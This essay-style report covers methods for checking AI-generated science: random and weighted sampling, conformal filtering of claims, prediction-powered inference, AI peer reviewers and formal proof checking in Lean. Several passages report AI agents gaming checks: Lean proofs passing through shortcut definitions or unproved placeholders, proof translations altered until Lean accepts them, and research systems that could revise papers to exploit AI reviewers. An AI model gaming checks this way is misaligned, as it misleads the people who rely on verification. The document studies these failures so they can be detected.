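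The sample also has to be random. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, describe groups of AI agents that wrote research notes, paper drafts and formal proofs in optimisation and physical science over several weeks. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but they estimate that a full review would take months and say they have not reviewed enough to know how much of the work is correct. Suppose they had checked 20 results drawn at random and found no errors. With perfect checking, up to 14% of the results could still be wrong. If the checkers caught only 30% of errors, up to 46% could be wrong. If they had instead started with the results that were easiest to follow, they could not calculate these limits.

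A laboratory that wants to check more of the outputs that look doubtful can give them a higher chance of selection in its random sample. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) explains that the estimate remains valid if each output's chance of selection is known and above zero, and each checked output is weighted by the inverse of that chance. An output that had a 10% chance of selection counts as ten outputs, and one that had a 50% chance counts as two.

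Choi and colleagues used a related method, grouping a model's answers by its stated confidence and sampling from each group. The model's confidence was often too high, but this did not bias the estimate, because the confidence only determined the groups. With 200 human labels, the typical error was 2.5 percentage points when they sampled in proportion to each group's size and 4.6 points when they took the same number from each group. A simple random sample would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points, so grouping reduced the error slightly with proportional sampling and increased it by a larger amount with equal sampling.

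### Removing claims until the rest are probably true

A laboratory can also start from the error rate it is willing to accept. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, apply conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting thresholds, to the separate claims in an answer. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect n questions of the kind the system will receive, and have the model answer them.
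2. Split each answer into separate claims, and give each claim a confidence score. The score that worked best came from generating five more answers and counting how many of them contained the claim.
3. Have people label every claim as true or false.
4. For each question, find the lowest safe threshold, meaning the lowest one at which it and every higher threshold leave only true claims.
5. Sort the n safe thresholds from lowest to highest and pick number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable share of answers with a false claim. Remove every claim in later answers that scores below it.

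For 50 questions and α = 20%, (51)(0.8) = 40.8, so the system rounds up and uses the 41st threshold. If the next question comes from the same source as the first 50, its own safe threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 possible places in the order. The chance that it falls at or below the 41st is 41/51, or 80.4%. In general, the probability that the filtered answer contains no false claims is at least 1 − α and, for this method, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). The proof does not depend on how good the scores are. If they are useless, the filter still meets its target, but it also removes most of the true claims.

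Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on GPT-4's answers to 50 questions for each of three tasks. For short biographies, the share of answers without a false claim rose from less than a third to about 80%, but the method removed roughly half of the claims. For mathematics problems, the share rose by about 15 percentage points, and the method removed only a tenth of the steps.

The guarantee holds only on average, both over the sets of calibration questions the laboratory might have drawn and over later questions. With a single set of 50 calibration questions and an 80% target, the true share of filtered answers that are free of errors will usually be between 69% and 90%. If three quarters of later questions are on familiar topics, where 95% of filtered answers are free of errors, the target can be met with only 35% free of errors on the rest. New scientific results would probably be in that last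 quarter.

An answer with no claims left also counts as a success, since it contains nothing false. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) notes that filtering often leaves answers incomplete or unhelpful, and that having a language model rewrite what remains can reintroduce false claims. Removing one step of a derivation can also leave the next without support. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to reasoning in which claims depend on one another.

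### When later outputs differ from the calibration set

This filter, like a threshold on a reward model's score, is reliable only if later answers resemble the labelled ones. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used claims written by GPT-4 to set thresholds, then filtered other models' answers. The share of answers without a false claim could fall below the target, most clearly for mathematics problems. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set brought the share back up to the target, but left many more answers empty.

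Even a change of settings after calibration can make conformal prediction miss its target. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested the more common use of the method, in which the system returns a set of possible answers that should include the right one. They tested eight small models on multiple-choice questions, with a target of including the right answer 90% of the time. When the settings stayed the same, the sets included it 90.2% of the time. When only the randomness of the model's output or the precision of its arithmetic had changed since calibration, the average was 63.9%, and the worst case was 50.8%. The drop was much smaller for other combinations of models and tasks, so its size is hard to predict without measuring it.

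Faulty labels cause a different problem, which no later test against the same labels will reveal. The filter controls how often people would find a false claim in an answer. If they notice false claims in only a share s of the answers that contain them, the true error rate can be as high as α/s. With α = 10% and s = 30%, up to a third of the answers could contain a false claim despite the 90% guarantee. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier projects.

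### Combining many AI verdicts with a few gold labels

A laboratory with thousands of accepted outputs may be able to afford gold labels for only a few hundred, while an AI judge could assess them all. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to use the AI verdicts without trusting them. The laboratory calculates the error rate according to the AI judge, measures on the gold-labelled sample how far the judge is off on average, and subtracts the difference:

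estimated error rate = AI's rate on all outputs − (AI's rate on the sample − gold rate on the sample).

Suppose there are 10,000 accepted outputs, and the AI judge flags 11.4% of them as wrong. In a random sample of 500 other accepted outputs, 50 are wrong according to gold labels, an error rate of 10%. The judge flags 45 of these and 10 correct ones, or 11% of the sample. The estimated error rate for the 10,000 outputs is therefore 11.4% − (11% − 10%) = 10.4%.

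The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 √(V₁/n + V₂/N),

where n is the number of gold labels, N is the number of outputs with only an AI verdict, V₁ is the variance of the difference between the AI and gold verdicts, and V₂ is the variance of the AI verdicts. In the example this gives a margin of 1.6 percentage points. The 500 gold labels alone would give 2.6 points, and matching the smaller margin without the AI judge would take nearly 1,300 of them.

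The gain depends on how good the judge is. If it flagged only 20 of the 50 wrong outputs, and the same 10 correct ones, the margin would be 2.5 points, hardly better than without the judge. A very poor judge can make the interval wider. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a later version that multiplies the AI verdicts by a weight. Any fixed weight leaves the estimate unbiased, and a well-chosen one keeps the variance no higher than with gold labels alone.

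Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, as the numbers of outputs grow, the interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time, however biased the AI's verdicts are. They also give versions for small samples. The proof holds only if the AI was not trained on this data and the gold-labelled outputs come from the same source as the rest.

They tested the method on existing scientific data, counting how many gold labels researchers would have needed to reach a given conclusion:

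| Question | With AI predictions | Gold labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| Are certain protein modifications more common in disordered regions? | 316 | 799 |
| Do more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms? | 189 | 449 |
| Has the Amazon lost forest? | 21 | 35 |

In each case, an interval calculated by treating the AI predictions as true missed the correct value.

A laboratory can correct for some kinds of change without new gold labels. If the mix of topics shifts but the error rate within each topic stays the same, the laboratory can reweight its existing gold-labelled outputs, provided it knows how the mix has changed. If errors become more or less common but the judge recognises each kind of output as well as before, the laboratory can estimate the judge's detection and false rejection rates from the old labels and apply them to the new outputs. If a new model makes different mistakes, neither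 correction works and the laboratory needs new gold labels.

### When the gold labels are wrong

Prediction-powered inference corrects the AI verdicts towards the human labels, so mistakes in the labels carry over into the estimate. If 10% of outputs are wrong, and the labelers catch 30% of these and wrongly reject 5% of the rest, the estimated error rate will settle at 7.5%, however many labels the laboratory buys.

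*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) measured the effect on a closely related method. In its simulations, an automatic classifier labelled 50,000 items and two people labelled a random tenth of them. When the method treated the people's combined labels as correct, its 95% intervals for a simple rate contained the true value 82% of the time in the easiest conditions, 57% in realistic ones and 43% in the hardest. Its intervals for a regression slope, which describes how the rate varies with another quantity, never contained the true value. Combining two people's labels didn't solve the problem because both tended to err on the same difficult items.

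The proposed remedy is to have experts determine the correct labels for a random sample of the human-labelled items. Their labels are used to correct the human labels, which are then used to correct the AI's. This brought the intervals' coverage back to about 95%. In realistic conditions, the corrected intervals were two and a half times as wide as the misleading ones, which gives some idea of how much false precision the faulty labels had produced.

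The experts must review some of the items on which the two people agreed, chosen with a known probability, as well as items on which they disagreed. Otherwise, the estimate would leave out every error that both people made. Chew and Williams suggest that people label 10–20% of all items and that experts review 10–25% of those. For 10,000 outputs, that is 100 to 500 expert verdicts. The correction depends on the accuracy of those verdicts, so any bias that the experts share carries over into the final estimate.

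## Adding AI reviewers to help the human ones

An AI reviewer is a language model that looks for faults in a paper, an analysis or another output. It costs far less than an expert's time, and it can go through code and supplementary files that people rarely open. To be useful, it must find faults that human reviewers miss without raising too many false alarms. Most published tests use papers by human authors, so they provide only indirect evidence about reviewing AI-produced science.

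### How an AI reviewer works

A model that gets only a request to "review this paper" tends to do it badly. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, describe a more elaborate system, which reviewed submissions to the AI conference AAAI-26 in late 2025. It works in four steps:

1. Software converts the paper to plain text, and the model receives both this and the original PDF.
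2. The model examines the paper five times, looking in turn at its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It can run Python code to check calculations and search the web for related work.
3. It combines its findings into a draft review.
4. It checks the draft for unsupported claims and for inconsistencies with the paper, then revises it.

The system lists strengths and weaknesses with references, but gives no score or recommendation. It reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under $1 each.

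To see whether the extra steps helped, the researchers had a language model plant 783 errors, one at a time, in papers from the previous year's conference. The full system caught 63.9% of them, compared with 42.9% for a single request. It did best on errors of correctness (76.4%) and worst on errors about the paper's significance (44.8%). The step that checked significance had caught 53.2% of the significance errors, but some of these were left out of the final review.

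A laboratory or journal can use an AI reviewer in three ways:

- **As an aid:** a human reviewer reads its comments and decides which to accept. A false alarm then costs a few minutes, and a missed error does extra harm only if the person stops looking for errors the AI didn't mention.
- **As a first filter:** it decides which outputs people will examine. Its detection rate matters much more here, because nobody may look again at what it lets through.
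- **As a replacement:** no person reviews the output, so the AI also has to find whatever a human reviewer would have found.

Conferences have mostly kept to the first use. AAAI promised that its system would not replace reviewers or make decisions. ICML (2026), another AI conference, offered authors AI feedback on about 4,500 papers before they submitted them, and didn't show the feedback to reviewers.

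### Scientists' ratings of 2,960 criticisms

The most detailed comparison of human and AI reviewers is *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, May 2026), in which 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three models released in late 2025. The models could read the supplementary files and code, run programs, and search the web, except for the publishers' sites, where they might have found the published reviews. Each model could make at most five criticisms per paper and had to support them with quotations.

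The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct. They rated the significance of the correct ones from 0 to 2, and then judged whether the evidence for those that mattered at all was sufficient. The last column gives the share of criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported:

| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance | Sufficient evidence | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
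| Top-rated human for each paper | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human for each paper | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The models were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more significant. Of the three models' leads in the last column, only GPT-5.2's is statistically significant.

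These figures are shares, and the human reviews were longer. The top-rated humans received 544 ratings that met all three standards, compared with 259 for GPT-5.2, so an author would have got about twice as many first-rate criticisms from the human reviewer. GPT-5.2 might have closed some of this gap without the limit of five.

The correctness ratings are also less reliable than they look. Two scientists rated 908 of the criticisms and agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time, but they rated most criticisms correct, so they would often have agreed by chance. Kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was only 0.28. These figures imply that when one scientist called a criticism wrong, the other agreed only about a third of the time.

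Kim and colleagues also paired each criticism with those that other reviewers had made of the same paper. The two criticisms made the same point in about 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers and about 3% of pairs from two human reviewers. Part of this gap arises because AI reviews contained about four criticisms and human reviews about nine, and longer reviews produce many more pairs that can't match. But two four-point reviews with one point in common would match in only 1 of 16 pairs, or 6%, which is still far below 21%. Three AI reviewers are therefore worth fewer than three independent ones, as the formula for correlated reviewers would predict.

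The scientists' written comments describe 16 recurring weaknesses of the AI reviewers. The most common was ignorance of a field's norms. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis, and the expert replied that CERN keeps such material internally and doesn't expect authors to share it, though an outsider might reasonably agree with the AI. The AI reviewers also made excessive demands and reported things as missing that were in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of future air quality ignored a known bias in climate models, although the paper had an equation and several lines of text on correcting it. Kim and colleagues think this happens because a model working through many files has to summarise what it has read, and loses details.

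The strengths the scientists mentioned most were checking statistics and reading the submitted code. One expert was impressed that GPT-5.2 compared a paper's equations with its code, which the expert rarely did because it takes so long.

For newer models, Kim and colleagues built an automatic version of the test with an AI judge in place of the scientists. It measures how many of a model's criticisms meet all three standards, and how many of the best human criticisms the model also makes:

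| Model | Its criticisms that met all three standards | Best human criticisms it also made |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.8% | 26.6% |
| GPT-5.4, up to 15 criticisms | 95.5% | 42.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.5% | 38.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.5% | 39.0% |

The newer models were not clearly better than the older ones. Allowing more criticisms made a larger difference than changing the model, and it didn't lower the quality of the criticisms.

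### One hundred planted errors

Ratings of criticisms don't show how many errors a reviewer missed. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, measured this by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers and giving the papers to leading models and to two commercial tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3. These are some of the results:

| System | Date of test | Errors caught | Comments on the ten papers |
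|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | June 2026 | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | March 2026 | 60 | 421 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 59 | 310 |
| Refine.ink | June 2026 | 57 | 305 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | 52 | 227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 42 | 203 |
| Reviewer3 | June 2026 | 30 | 125 |

The best result, 71%, is more than twice the share of planted errors that referees found in the trials at medical journals, but the comparison is rough because the papers and errors were different. The 71% also depends on how hard Litvak made the test. The models caught nearly all of the first set of errors, which Litvak then replaced with subtler ones. A language model decided whether each comment matched a planted error, and Litvak checked only some of its decisions. However, Litvak cites a similar study across eight subject areas, in which the best system found 71.6%.

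Together, the 11 systems in Litvak's full results caught 93 of 100 errors. If their misses had been unrelated and every error equally hard to find, they would have missed only about one error in 6,500. Combining systems still helps a great deal, but somebody has to read the 3,641 comments they made, about 364 per paper, many of them presumably duplicates.

All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted from one paper the details of its advance registration and the statement that it reported all measures and exclusions. Without these, a reader should ask whether the researchers had tried other analyses and left them out, but no system flagged this possibility.

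This weakness is serious for AI-produced science because a paper may leave out failed runs or a change of dataset. Giving the AI reviewer the log may not be enough, because Litvak also cites a test in which models did badly at spotting deleted passages even when given both the original and the edited text. Having ordinary software index the log would be safer.

Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made about 440 comments that matched no planted error. Some of these may point to real faults in the original papers, while others may be trivial or wrong. The missing measurement matters most to anyone who wants to use an AI reviewer as a first filter. GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments per paper, so a rule that rejected every paper with a comment would probably reject them all. A laboratory needs a stricter rule and has to measure how many flawed papers and how many sound ones that rule rejects.

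### Are AI reviews better than the best human ones?

In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (October 2026), King and Worthington reported that AI reviews were better than expert ones by every measure they could construct. They compared reviews of 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before submission. The 134 human reviews were unusually good, and 88% of the manuscript authors who answered a survey rated the reviews they received as high or very high quality.

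Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every manuscript. GPT-5.5 then compared each AI review with the human one in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. The AI review won 132 of the 134 comparisons and the other two were undecided, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). Three former journal editors also compared ten of the pairs, without knowing that one review in each pair came from an AI. They preferred the AI review in 26 of their 30 judgments.

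Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects to both AI models and editors as judges of the reviews. AI models produce similar reasoning, so one may favour another's work. The editors had not read the papers as closely as an author or referee would, so they couldn't judge the reviews' scientific depth.

King and Worthington anticipated the first objection. Turner (2026) notes in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that they chose a judge from a different developer, and that the AI reviews kept their advantage when they compared only reviews of similar length or rewrote the human reviews in an AI style. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that GPT-5.5 judged the overall comparison from the reviews alone, but that giving it the manuscripts later made almost no difference. These checks make it unlikely that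 style or length explains the result, but the two models might still share opinions about which criticisms matter. This is plausible given how often AI reviewers made the same points in the Nature-family study.

Li's second objection is harder to answer. Someone who compares two reviews without having read the paper can judge how thorough and plausible they sound, but can hardly tell whether they are right. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, adds that the editors may not have been experts in the papers' fields and that a language model wrote the criteria for the comparison.

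King and Worthington checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. A claim was judged wrong in 5.5% of the assessments for AI reviews (57 of 1,039) and 15.9% of those for human reviews (152 of 956). This is the study's best evidence about correctness, and it seems to contradict the scientists in the Nature-family study, who found the models less accurate than the top-rated human reviewer. King and Worthington's later study used a newer model and mostly social science papers. It also used a different standard, counting a claim as wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it. Demands that ignore a field's normal practice would usually pass this check, although they were the most common weakness that Kim and colleagues' scientists reported.

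The study also didn't count the errors that each review missed. RapidPeer asks reviewers for constructive suggestions rather than a verdict on whether a paper is sound. King and Worthington did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers. Turner concludes that AI reviews can help authors improve a paper, but that an accountable person still needs to decide what to publish.

Other comparisons of human and AI reviews have had mixed results. King and Worthington cite two from 2026. In one, human reviewers of 119 articles at *BMJ Open* raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In the other, two editors at a cardiology journal rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher than human ones on five of seven criteria. Li describes a third study, in which authors preferred human reviews on everything except clarity and politeness.

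### What happened when conferences used AI reviews

Unlike Li's quick-reading editors, authors have read their own papers closely, but they have an interest in the verdict. Biswas and colleagues asked AAAI-26 authors and committee members to rate both the human and the AI reviews, and received 5,834 responses. On a scale from −2 to 2, the AI reviews scored 0.67 higher than the human ones for identifying technical errors, 0.61 higher for raising points the reader hadn't considered, and 0.48 higher for thoroughness. Respondents also found them more likely to dwell on minor issues (by 0.38) and to contain technical errors of their own (by 0.22).

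Overall, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Committee members were less enthusiastic than authors. Of those who answered, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. The most common complaint in the written comments was that the AI reviews judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly.

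The survey was voluntary, and authors returned only 575 responses about AI reviews for almost 23,000 papers. Everyone also knew which review came from the AI. Li points out that authors did not have to answer every point in the AI review, and thinks they would have liked it less if that had been required.

Only 13.8% of committee members said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. The review may have mostly confirmed what they already thought, or they may not have taken it seriously. Because every paper received an AI review, the conference had no comparison group to test whether the AI reviews improved its decisions.

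A randomised trial avoids this last problem. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI system at the ICLR 2025 conference that commented on human reviews instead of writing its own. An hour after a reviewer in a randomly chosen group submitted a review, the system posted suggestions about three common kinds of problem. The reviewer could then revise the review or ignore the suggestions. James Zou, one of the researchers, says in Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026) that the feedback improved review quality and made reviewers more engaged across more than 20,000 reviews.

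Using AI this way leaves the first judgement to the human, so reviewers have less opportunity to defer to the AI. But a clearer and more specific review doesn't necessarily catch more errors, and nobody knew how many errors these submissions contained. A newer experiment by NeurIPS (2026) randomly assigns reviewers to work alone, to consult a language model freely, or to consult it with guidance. Senior committee members who don't know which reviewers had help then assess the reviews. This experiment will also measure the quality of reviews rather than the share of errors they catch.

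### Polished and fabricated papers

The people who wrote the papers in these studies had no particular reason to write for an AI reviewer. Liu and colleagues, who proposed approving research plans before anyone knows the results, collect evidence on what can happen when someone does write for one. AI reviewers have given passing scores to papers that reported experiments nobody had carried out, and rewording a paper without changing its content has changed its score. Some AI reviewers noted concerns about a paper's integrity and still scored it highly. A laboratory should therefore read the comments as well as the scores, and have a person check the data and logs whenever there is a concern about integrity.

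An AI research system that revises a paper until an AI reviewer approves it can exploit these weaknesses without anyone intending it to, much as a model in training can overoptimise a reward model.

One precaution is to use a second AI reviewer that had no part in the writing process. Turner describes a similar proposal for journals by King and Worthington, in which authors would revise their papers using a journal's public review instructions, and the editor would then run another AI review with private ones. Using a different model for the second review would make the two reviewers less likely to miss the same problems.

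### What a human adds, and how to measure it

In the Nature-family study, a single AI reviewer made 27.1% of the criticisms that a given human reviewer had made, about as many as a second human did (25.8%). All three AI reviewers together made 46.3%. They made 59.2% of the human criticisms that met all three standards, so authors with only AI reviews would have missed about two fifths of the best human criticisms. Many of the missed criticisms probably depended on knowing the field. Zou similarly finds AI strongest on inconsistencies that anyone can check, such as a number in a table that differs from the text, and weaker on judging whether research is new or important.

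For a laboratory that wants to keep errors out, the relevant figure is the share of errors that a person catches among those the AI missed. If the AI reviewer catches a share a of all errors, and the person catches a share h of the rest, then

combined detection rate = a + (1 − a)h.

Suppose the AI catches 70 of 100 planted errors and a person working alone catches 30. If the two find errors independently, the person will catch 9 of the 30 that the AI missed, for a total of 79. If the person mostly notices the obvious errors that the AI also finds, the total might be only 73. The person's detection rate is 30% in both cases, so the laboratory can't tell from that rate which situation it is in.

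A laboratory could measure h as follows:

1. Plant errors in analyses of the kind it normally reviews, including omissions, and add some sound analyses.
2. Run the AI reviewer on all of them and record which errors it misses.
3. Assign human reviewers at random either to see the AI's comments from the start or to write their own review first.
4. In each group, count the errors that people found and the AI didn't, the AI's false alarms that they rejected, and its correct comments that they wrongly dismissed.

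The third step shows whether seeing the AI's comments first makes people stop looking for other errors. The fourth step also measures a benefit that h leaves out, because a person who finds no new errors can still help by sorting the AI's comments. GPT-5.5 produced 51 comments per paper in Litvak's test, and sorting them at five minutes each would take over four hours per paper.

Estimating h precisely requires many errors that the AI missed. If people catch 6 of 30 such errors, h could be from about 10% to 37%. AI reviews are cheap, so a laboratory can plant several hundred errors, run the AI on all of them, and have people review mainly the analyses in which the AI missed something. The laboratory should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, since a newer model can do worse. In Litvak's test, Claude Opus 4.8 caught fewer errors than the older Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were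 the newest models in these studies.

If h turns out to be close to zero and people dismiss good comments as readily as bad ones, a final human check of the AI's review adds little. The same experts could do more by producing gold labels for a random sample of accepted outputs, or by choosing the questions and methods at an earlier gate.

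## Replacing opinion with a test: proof checkers, reruns and experiments

Mechanical and experimental tests can replace a reviewer's opinion on some claims. Each test covers only part of what a paper claims, so people still have to judge the rest:

| Output | Test | What a pass establishes | What people must still judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | A proof assistant checks every step | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the formal statement matches the paper's claim |
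| Bound on an optimisation problem | A program checks a certificate, a file of evidence for the bound | The bound holds for the problem as entered | Whether the problem as entered matches the real one |
| Data analysis | Someone reruns the code on the original data | The code produces the reported numbers | Whether the data and method suit the question |
| New material | A laboratory makes it and measures its structure | The measurements fit the claimed structure | Whether a known material would fit equally well |
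| Hypothesis | A new experiment tests its prediction | The predicted effect occurred in those conditions | Whether the proposed explanation is the right one |

### What a proof assistant leaves open

A theorem in Lean consists of a statement and a proof. A small program called the kernel checks only the proof, so mistakes in the statement can go unnoticed. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This is false because 0 is a natural number in Lean, and the two sides are equal when a = b = c = 0.

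That mistake would soon be noticed, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite work in kinetic theory in which a statement about a class of functions was trivially true because the class contained only the zero function. Lean accepted it, but a human reviewer caught the problem.

AI systems sometimes take shortcuts of this kind. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a 2026 project in which 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition. In another, an audit rejected 19 of 44 proofs because they used a placeholder that tells Lean to assume a result without proof. Lean can list every assumption behind a proof, which exposes the placeholder. A shortcut in a definition doesn't appear in that list, so someone has to read the definitions.

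Lean code may also prove less than the paper does. OpenAI's October release included 290 theorems with Lean code, and Xena reports that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who knows only that a paper comes with Lean code could easily assume that the code proves the paper's main theorem.

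A correct formal theorem doesn't show that the written proof is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, note that an AI system translating a proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. They report that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow doesn't match its written proof. The Lean version is enough for someone who only wants to use the theorem, provided the theorem is stated correctly, but anyone adapting the method to another equation also needs a correct written proof.

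Bastounis and colleagues also argue mathematically that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often translations go wrong in practice.

### Errors in a 15,000-page proof

Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite symmetries, somewhat as prime numbers are the building blocks of whole numbers. About 100 mathematicians proved that a certain list of these groups is complete, in more than 500 articles totalling roughly 15,000 pages. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a complete Lean version of the proof. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce about 43.1 million lines of code.

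The project found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions. Axiom counts 34 departures from the published record as noteworthy, or about one for every 440 pages. The most substantial concerned the unbalanced group theorem, which helps to show that nothing is missing from the list. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem's 1986 proof, which mathematicians had relied on for 40 years, depends on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem is still true, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it by another route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

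Somebody still needs to check the formal statement of the classification. The file that contains it depends on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. About 5,600 of those lines hold the crucial definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases that belong to no larger family. In mid-November, the mathematician who writes Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

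The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded. If a definition described the wrong group, the real group would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But a definition that is too broad could let extra groups onto the list and make the theorem easier to prove. People should therefore still read the 5,600 lines, which is much less work than checking 15,000 pages.

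### What people did for the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge released the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, as 17 million lines of Lean code. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it came with a four-page note and no paper, so referees had no written proof to read. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Volunteers matched it to the vetted statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and also tested the code itself. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof, which several checkers written in different programming languages accepted.

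Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also records that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and that its 8,322 Mathlib files match the official copies byte for byte. The file comparison matters because someone who altered a definition in the library could change what the statement means without changing its wording.

People could do all of this without following the argument, but they still had to write the statement, choose the checks and run them. Running them can be hard. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory. Anthropic then gave the author temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

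It also helped that a trusted statement already existed. When someone may have a motive to cheat, Lean's manual recommends that a trusted person write the statement and that a tool then confirm the proof proves exactly that statement. Other famous problems are harder to state. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, and an expert would have to review all of them.

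Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported on 25 November that the proof still lacked a complete human explanation and recognition from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for proving the hypothesis. Mathematicians can trust the result without the explanation, but they need it to learn from the proof.

### When the checker is wrong

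In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number N with 3N + 1. Lean and an independent checker called nanoda both accepted the proof, but it was invalid. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Lean's kernel left out a check in one unusual situation, which made it possible to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after someone isolated the bug.

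Nanoda did perform the missing check, but the disproof had passed an older version with an unrelated bug that its developers had recently fixed. A third checker, lean4lean, shared Lean's bug because its developer had carried over that part of Lean's design. Extra checkers, like extra reviewers, add less protection when they tend to make the same mistakes.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. De Moura is more positive about independent checkers, since the false proof needed two different bugs to get through. An up-to-date copy of nanoda would presumably have rejected it, so a second checker still seems worthwhile if people keep it current.

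Lean now comes with four additional proof checkers. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that its checking method is consistent, assuming that standard set theory is. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) notes that bugs could remain in the software that compiles and runs con-leche. Breitner, who supervised con-leche's development, has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026).

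A new checker with few users deserves less trust. In the experiment by Gusev and Bernal Neira, AI agents wrote software that calculates lower bounds for optimisation problems. If the problem is to minimise a cost, a lower bound is a figure that no solution can beat. The software also produced certificates for a separate program to check. The number of certified bounds changed as follows:

| Stage | Certified bounds, out of 289 problems |
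|---|---|
| First report | 269 (93%) |
| Same records, checked again after repairs | 188 (65%) |
| New run with the repaired software | 203 (70%) |

Another AI agent had audited the checker and found that it accepted invalid steps. The checker did not enforce some conditions the arguments required, and some supposedly exact calculations were off by up to about 0.0000000002. Nobody showed that any bound was false, but 81 of the original 269 no longer had a valid certificate, so a user would have had to take them on trust.

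A laboratory can also test the checker with planted errors, by taking valid certificates, breaking one rule in each, and confirming that the checker rejects them all. Tests that use only valid certificates would never reveal the fault that the agents found.

### Rerunning the code

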